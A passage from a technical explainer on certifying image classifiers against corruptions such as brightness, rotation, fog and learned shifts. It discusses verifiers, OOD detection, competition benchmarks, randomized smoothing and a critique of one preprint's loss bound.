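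A complete verifier may also add misleading certificates, because it can prove stability where looser bounds fail. In the example network, interval bounds give a lower bound of −0.6 on the wrong class's lead in the ball around 8, so they do not certify the wrong prediction there. They certify it only for inputs above 8.6, whereas a complete verifier certifies it for every input above 4.6. For inputs between these two values, only the complete verifier gives the user a misleading certificate.

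A complete verifier's extra certificates also cover correct predictions, which are usually the large majority on clean images but may not be on heavily corrupted ones. If the extra certificates on the shrunken signs were split between right and wrong predictions in the same proportion as the predictions themselves, about three in five would be for wrong predictions on the two convolutional networks.

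A network can therefore keep nearly all its certificates in fog even if many of its predictions there are wrong. In the extreme case, where a network calls every image a ship, a complete verifier certifies every prediction at every radius, and on a test set with ten equally common classes, 90% of the certificates are misleading. To detect this, the tester can also run the complete verifier on the misclassified images that the earlier test sets aside, with the predicted class in place of the true one, and report how many it certifies.

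### Checking for unfamiliar inputs first

Franco and colleagues recommend combining certificates with OOD detection. The detector sends unfamiliar inputs to a person or a backup system, and the user relies on a certificate only if the detector accepts the input. Franco and colleagues compared the two methods as competing detectors and did not test the combination, but their results suggest how well the detection step could work. On the network trained with outlier exposure, a softmax threshold that accepts 95% of the traffic signs accepts only 0.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so almost no certified photographs would reach the user. On the adversarially trained network, the corresponding threshold accepts 96% of the photographs, which makes the check practically useless.

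Training can improve a network's detection of unfamiliar images, but mostly of those very unlike its training images. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence throughout small balls around noise images. For a CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100 without raising the test error, but the average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 0.764.

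*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) gives more recent figures for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Stoica and colleagues made about 25 noisy copies of each image, computed a confidence-based score for each copy and took the median. Averaged over six foreign datasets, this median score had an AUC of 83.7, and the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 54% of foreign ones. The instability of the score across the noisy copies did worse on its own, with an AUC of 70.5. Stoica and colleagues note that some very unfamiliar images have scores that are stable but low. Their detector therefore rewards stability only when the median score is above a threshold that 95% of familiar images pass. This agrees with the traffic-sign results, in which stability without confidence was a poor sign of familiarity.

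Corrupted images pose a different problem from foreign ones because many predictions on them are correct. The adversarially trained network classified 71.9% of the rotated signs correctly, so a detector that rejected every rotated sign would remove all the misleading certificates but also discard about 72 correct predictions for every 28 wrong ones. If the detector accepted them all, the user would be left with certificates whose AUC is 77.2. A useful detector would have to identify the images that the network misclassifies, which is harder than detecting rotation or fog.

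Detectors can also be attacked, by raising the score of a foreign image until the detector accepts it or lowering the score of a familiar one until the detector rejects it. One can try to prove that no small change will do this, but the guarantees are still weak. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, computed proven upper limits on the confidence that a foreign image could reach within its ball, for networks with random elements such as dropout. For their largest network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUC was 29.5% and the AUC under attack was 67.4%, at a radius of only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. The true worst-case AUC lies between the two, and because the guaranteed value is below 50%, the proof doesn't show that the detector beats chance. For a small digit network tested against letters at radius 0.01,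 these figures were 65.0% and 86.9%.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes the same division of labour from an engineering perspective. Verification before deployment gives strong guarantees where it is feasible but cannot replace checks during operation, while OOD detectors depend on the model and dataset and give no absolute guarantees. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists other things for an autonomous system to monitor besides unfamiliar inputs, including sensor data, the flow of data through the system and the model's response time. In its scheme, the detector also checks for gradual shifts across many inputs. Detecting a shift can lead to retraining the model and revising the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe to use.

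## Writing the corruption into the property

A certificate for a small ball around a clean image doesn't cover the foggy version of that image. But a verifier can work with any set of inputs one can specify, so the corruption itself can define the set. The verifier then has to prove that the network classifies the image correctly at every corruption strength up to some limit.

In the three-neuron example network, a corruption moved the clean input from 0 to 3.2, and the ball of radius 1 around 3.2 contained counterexamples between 3.6 and 4.2. The new property instead covers every input that the corruption produces on the way, the interval from 0 to 3.2. The margin is never below 0.1 there, so a complete verifier proves the property. The network therefore withstands this corruption, but not the corruption followed by an attack of size 1. This proof does not refute the 2021 expectation, which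 is about balls around corrupted images.

### Brightness as a linear layer

Brightening an image x by b adds the same number b to every pixel value. For a fixed image, the result is a linear function of b. One can therefore place a new layer in front of the network f, with b as its only input, a weight of 1 for every pixel and the pixel values of x as constants:

g(b) = f(x + b·**1**), where **1** is the image whose pixel values are all 1.

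If f is a ReLU network, so is g. The property "g predicts the right class for every b from −0.1 to 0.1" is an ordinary robustness property over a single input number, and a complete verifier can decide it exactly.

Valid pixel values end at 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons per pixel value can enforce this:

clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

For a CIFAR-10 image, this adds 6,144 neurons, most of them stable. For example, if b ranges from 0 to 0.1, only pixels that start above 0.9 can reach the upper limit.

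A brightness change of 0.1 takes a photograph far outside the usual balls, but the verifier only has to search a short interval. It can split that interval into smaller and smaller pieces, which works well for one or two inputs. PyRAT, for example, can split the inputs on small problems and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues.

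Several other corruptions are linear in their strength. Changing the contrast by a factor c turns x into m + c(x − m), where m is the image's average. Blending the image with a fixed fog pattern P gives (1 − t)x + tP, which is linear in t. Gaussian blur is not linear in its width, because the pixel values depend on the width through exponentials.

The same construction can include an adversarial perturbation e. If the network's input is x + b·**1** + e, where no entry of e exceeds ε in absolute value, one proof covers the ε-balls around all the brightened images. The verifier then has 3,073 input variables instead of one, which removes most of the computational advantage.

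### Rotation and scaling

When an image rotates, each pixel takes its new value from a point that usually lies between the original pixels, so the software computes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc, and the pixel's value follows a curve with a kink wherever the point passes into a different group of four pixels.

The crudest way to describe this to a verifier is to give it the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the whole range of angles. The resulting box contains every rotated image, but also many images that no single angle produces. DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues presented in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), keeps the connection between the pixels by enclosing each pixel value between two linear functions of the angle. To find these functions, it fits lines to the values at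 sampled angles, bounds how far the true value can go beyond the lines at the angles in between, and shifts the lines by that amount so that the bounds are sound.

Suppose one pixel has the value A = t² and another the value B = t, where t runs from 0 to 1, and the network's margin is 0.2 + B − A. The box allows A = 1 and B = 0 together, so its lower bound on the margin is −0.8. With linear bounds, A ≤ t, so the margin is at least 0.2 + t − t = 0.2, which is the exact minimum.

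The lines usually leave a gap, so a complete verifier that uses these bounds gives exact answers about an enlarged set and may reject a network that is correct at every angle. Splitting the range of angles into pieces shrinks the gap. For A = t², the largest gap between the curve and the upper line over a range of width w is w²/4, so halving the range reduces it to a quarter. A property that holds with some margin is therefore provable with enough pieces, but each additional parameter, such as scale or shear, multiplies the number of pieces. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) call the performance of deterministic methods for geometric transformations unsatisfactory on realistic datasets and propose a smoothing method instead.

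### Corruptions learned from data

Snow has no convenient formula. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues replace the formula with a generator G, a network that learns from examples to turn a clean image x and a short list of numbers, the code, into a corrupted version of x. They posted the work in 2022, and it appeared at an IEEE security conference in February 2023. Two further networks compute the mean μ(x) and the spread σ(x) of the codes that suit the image x. The set to verify is

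S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

Because x is fixed, μ(x) and σ(x) are constants. The verifier receives the generator and the classifier joined into one network, with z as the variable input and δ as the radius. At δ = 0 the set contains one image, an average corrupted version of x. A larger δ adds versions that differ more from the average.

Image generators usually end in a layer of sigmoids, S-shaped functions that keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Those of Wu and colleagues have 784 sigmoids for digits and 3,072 for photographs. Branch and bound can't settle sigmoids exactly, as it can ReLU neurons. Earlier work on verification with generators avoided the problem by assuming piecewise linear ones. Wu and colleagues instead tighten the bounds on the sigmoids only where a failed proof shows that it is necessary:

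1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Run Marabou, a verifier for piecewise linear networks, on the result. If it proves the property, the property also holds for the real network, because the lines enclose everything the sigmoids can do.
3. Otherwise Marabou returns a counterexample. If every sigmoid has its correct output in it, the counterexample is genuine and the search ends.
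4. If some sigmoids have impossible outputs, add a tighter bound to them and return to step 2.

Suppose a sigmoid's input ranges from −2 to 2. At input 1 its true output is 0.73, but the two starting lines allow anything from about 0.43 to 0.78, so Marabou might return a counterexample with an output of 0.5. The refinement adds a lower bound of two line segments that meet on the curve at (1, 0.73). The left segment may have a slope of 0.25, the sigmoid's maximum, and the right a slope of 0.15, so that it ends on the curve at input 2. This rules out an output of 0.5 at input 1. Each bend adds a case for Marabou to split, so the method adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles this limit in each later round.

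Wu and colleagues compared three verifiers by the largest δ that each could certify within 20 minutes per query, averaged over 100 correctly classified images. They used ten pairs of generator and classifier, six for sheared digits and four for foggy CIFAR-10 photographs. These are the results for one pair of each kind:

| Verifier | Sheared digits | Foggy photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds only | 0.104 | 0.219 |
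| Linear bounds on sigmoids, branch and bound for the rest | 0.139 | 0.273 |
| The same with refinement of the sigmoids | 0.157 | 0.287 |

Across all ten pairs, branch and bound on the ReLU neurons increased the certified δ by 25–41%, and refining the sigmoids added another 5–13%. So most of the gain in precision comes from treating the ReLU neurons exactly, as a complete verifier does. The refinement took longer, for example 84 seconds instead of 8 on the digits in the table.

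### Whether the refinement procedure is complete

The theorems in Wu and colleagues' main text establish soundness, meaning that a "proved" result is always correct, and so is a counterexample that passes the check in step 3. The theorems don't establish that the procedure always stops. Each round excludes the current false counterexample, but infinitely many others may remain.

If the property's smallest margin is above zero, the procedure should eventually stop. Each new bound touches the curve, which also rules out large errors at nearby inputs, so a sigmoid can have a large error in only finitely many rounds. After that, the remaining errors are too small to use up the margin, and the proof succeeds. This assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited time and bounds whose slopes stay limited.

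When a genuine counterexample exists, there is no such assurance. Marabou's candidates are made up of points on straight lines, which may get ever closer to the curve without lying exactly on it. Running the real network on each candidate would settle most of these cases, but as published, the procedure is sound but not provably complete. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable for networks with a single layer of sigmoids, a class that includes their joined networks. A complete method therefore exists in principle, though they consider it computationally prohibitive.

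A tester who needs a complete answer could train a generator that ends in the two-neuron clipping function instead of sigmoids. The joined network would then be piecewise linear, so a complete verifier could decide the property exactly, but the generator might be less realistic.

### Results on digits and photographs

Wu and colleagues also tested ordinarily trained classifiers against a wider range of learned corruptions. The table gives the number of images, out of 100 that the network classified correctly, for which they proved robustness:

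| Data and corruption | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Digits, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photographs, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
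| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Fog is the hardest of the four corruptions for photographs, but the rows are not strictly comparable. The radius δ is a multiple of σ(x), which depends on the image and the generator, so δ = 0.5 may allow thick fog but only slight blur. The table also doesn't separate counterexamples from timeouts. Shear at δ = 0.5 took 136 seconds on average. If that average includes all 100 queries, at most 11 can have reached the 20-minute limit, and nearly all the failures were counterexamples.

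Even the largest δ may cover only a small part of the corruption. The competition's benchmark of sheared digits has 792 inputs, eight more than the 784 pixels of a digit. The extra eight are presumably the generator's code. If they are independent and standard normal, as is usual for such generators, fewer than one in 2,000 random codes has all eight numbers within 0.5 of the mean. Unless most of the eight numbers have no effect on the generator's output, a typical sheared digit lies outside S(x) at δ = 0.5.

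Another experiment compared four ways of training a digit classifier. Besides standard training, there were invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that predict equally well across several data sources, adversarial training, and model-based data augmentation (MDA), which trains on images with the expected corruption. The certified shares refer to 500 correctly classified images per network, and all figures are percentages:

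| Training | Plain accuracy, clean | Plain accuracy, sheared | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| IRM | 97.8 | 78.7 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| Adversarial | 97.0 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 73.8 |
| MDA | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 86.6 |

IRM and adversarial training had almost the same accuracy on sheared digits, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified half as many images for IRM as for adversarial training. Plain accuracy on corrupted data was therefore a poor guide to provable robustness. MDA did best on sheared digits and lost less than one point of clean accuracy, but it relied on the corruption being known in advance.

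### Shift benchmarks in the competition

The sheared digits were one of the 16 regular benchmarks of the 2025 verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN scored 1,600 points in that track under the rule that tolerated tiny rounding errors. This was the maximum of 100 points per benchmark, so no other program did better on any of them. We can't tell from the total how many of the shear queries it answered. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when the developers of a newcomer called ACT listed it among those they entered, according to Ladner and colleagues.

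MetaRoom, another regular benchmark, concerns camera movement in indoor scenes. Its designers computed the images that a slightly moved or turned camera would take, and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier receives only these ranges, so even a complete verifier decides a stricter property than robustness to camera movement. The movements are very small, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A third benchmark, LinearizeNN, uses a generator that produces runway images for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Two of the generator's four inputs describe the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two represent changes in the environment.

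Competitors have so far had to join generator and classifier into one network, partly because the competition's language for properties was too limited. The new version of the language, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one property. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the 2026 regular track had a version in the new language. A tester could in principle include a corruption formula or a separate generator in the property, if the verifier supports the necessary operations.

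### Recent work on blur and lighting

*veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial project on wildfire detection, has gone furthest in modelling a specific camera. The camera manufacturer's formula for blur contains operations that verifiers don't support, so the project trained a small network to imitate it. The network's four inputs are the blur width, the intensity of the target and two spatial offsets. A fixed layer then inserts the blurred target into a background image, which goes to the detector. *veriFIRE* calls the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise, but the proof holds only for the imitation.

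*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies a similar idea to a driving controller. It learns a compact code for road images and verifies the controller on regions of codes. One set of codes comes from images with brightness changes of up to 0.2 in either direction, and another from images with motion blur of up to six pixels.

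*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) tests networks that label every pixel of large images against an attacker who darkens a growing number of pixels, at a strength of 5/255. Its guarantees are probabilistic, so the method does not provide complete verification. None of these three works covers fog.

### The smoothing counterparts

Randomized smoothing can also add noise to a corruption's parameter instead of to the pixels. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) does this and certifies the majority vote. For brightness, the classifier votes over copies of the image with random brightness changes, and the formula for the certified radius from the earlier section applies with the brightness parameter b in place of the pixels. With noise of 0.2 on b and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the vote stays the same for any brightness change up to 0.26. The pixel-noise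 certificate of radius 0.32 in that section covered a uniform change of only 0.006 on a CIFAR-10 photograph.

This works if applying the corruption twice is the same as applying it once with another parameter. For example, brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3, unless pixel values are clipped. Li, Weber and colleagues call such corruptions resolvable and count brightness, contrast, translation and Gaussian blur among them. For Gaussian blur, whose strength can't be negative, they found that exponentially distributed noise works better than the usual Gaussian noise.

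Rotation is not resolvable, because each rotation interpolates between pixels, so two small rotations blur the image more than one large one. *TSS* handles it by sampling many angles and computing a sound upper bound on how much the image can differ between them. If the certificates around the sampled images cover these differences, they cover every angle. On ImageNet, it reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% for all rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. Li, Weber and colleagues believe theirs was the first method to reach a useful certified accuracy on ImageNet for such transformations. The deterministic methods above work on much smaller networks.

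Other corruptions, such as zoom blur and pixelation, have no convenient formula. Hao and colleagues train a surrogate network of the form H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)) to imitate them, where θ is the strength of the corruption and x is the image. They add noise to both θ and the internal sum F₁(θ) + F₂(x), and obtain a certified radius that resembles the one for resolvable corruptions but is smaller by a factor M*. This factor is at least 1 and grows as the surrogate's output departs further from simple addition. They also bound the effect of the imitation error and say that it can be ignored in practice.

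Like all smoothing, both methods certify a vote rather than the network itself.

### Guarantees over sets of distributions

A different kind of guarantee concerns the average loss on a whole population of images. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, a preprint from February, measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one has to move the images of one population to obtain the other. They claim that

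average loss after the shift ≤ average loss before + ρ · L,

where ρ is a limit on that distance and L a limit on how fast the loss can change with the input. The claim assumes that the shift alters how often each image occurs but not the correct labels for a given image.

As stated, the inequality is false. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 below 0.5 and label 1 above, and a predictor always outputs 0. If the loss is the difference between output and label, its average is 0.5. L, which Gokavarapu and colleagues compute from the predictor's sensitivity, is 0 because the output never changes. If the inputs are instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the distance between the two populations is 0.25 and the labelling rule is unchanged. The average loss is then 1, but the claimed limit is still 0.5. The error comes from a lemma whose proof compares the loss at two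 inputs as if both had the same distribution of labels.

The inequality does hold if every image keeps its label while it moves, as in CIFAR-10-C, but it is then too weak to be much use. Brightening a photograph by 0.1 moves it by about 5.5 in Euclidean distance. For a loss between 0 and 1, the limit is then informative only if L is below 0.18, which is probably out of reach for an accurate network. Gokavarapu and colleagues report no experiments. Their worked examples are a linear predictor with one input, a formula with five inputs and a cost estimate for a small ReLU network.

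### What the modelled corruption leaves out

A proof about one corruption covers only that corruption. A network that is provably stable under every brightness change up to 0.2 may still fail under a slight blur. In tests, *TSS* classifiers also did better on the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, which their training did not target, but these results do not guarantee robustness.

A learned corruption generator may also fail to reproduce real weather. Wu and colleagues rely on a theorem from earlier work, which states that under favourable training conditions the generator can, with high probability, produce an image close to each real corrupted one. The classifier can still fail in the small gap between the two images, and Wu and colleagues concede that the conditions may not hold in practice. Adding a small ball around every generated image could close the gap, but it would make every pixel an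 input again.

A failed proof helps find such faults because it produces a counterexample, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier misread a plausible foggy image or the generator produced an implausible one. A successful proof provides no such image, so a generator that produces too little fog makes proofs easier without any warning. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend also inspecting samples of the generated images. Training data can also be an obstacle, because the generator may need pictures of the same street in different conditions, which are costly to collect.

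The property also starts from a clean image, which a car already driving through fog doesn't have. This hardly matters for brightness. If the lighting shifted by no more than 0.2 and no pixel reached its limit, the normally lit image is among the brightness changes of up to 0.2 around the received image. If the verifier proves that the prediction is constant over that range, both images get the same prediction, though it may be wrong. Snow can't be undone in this way because the flakes hide part of the scene, so a tester can prove properties about snow only in advance, on test images taken in clear weather.
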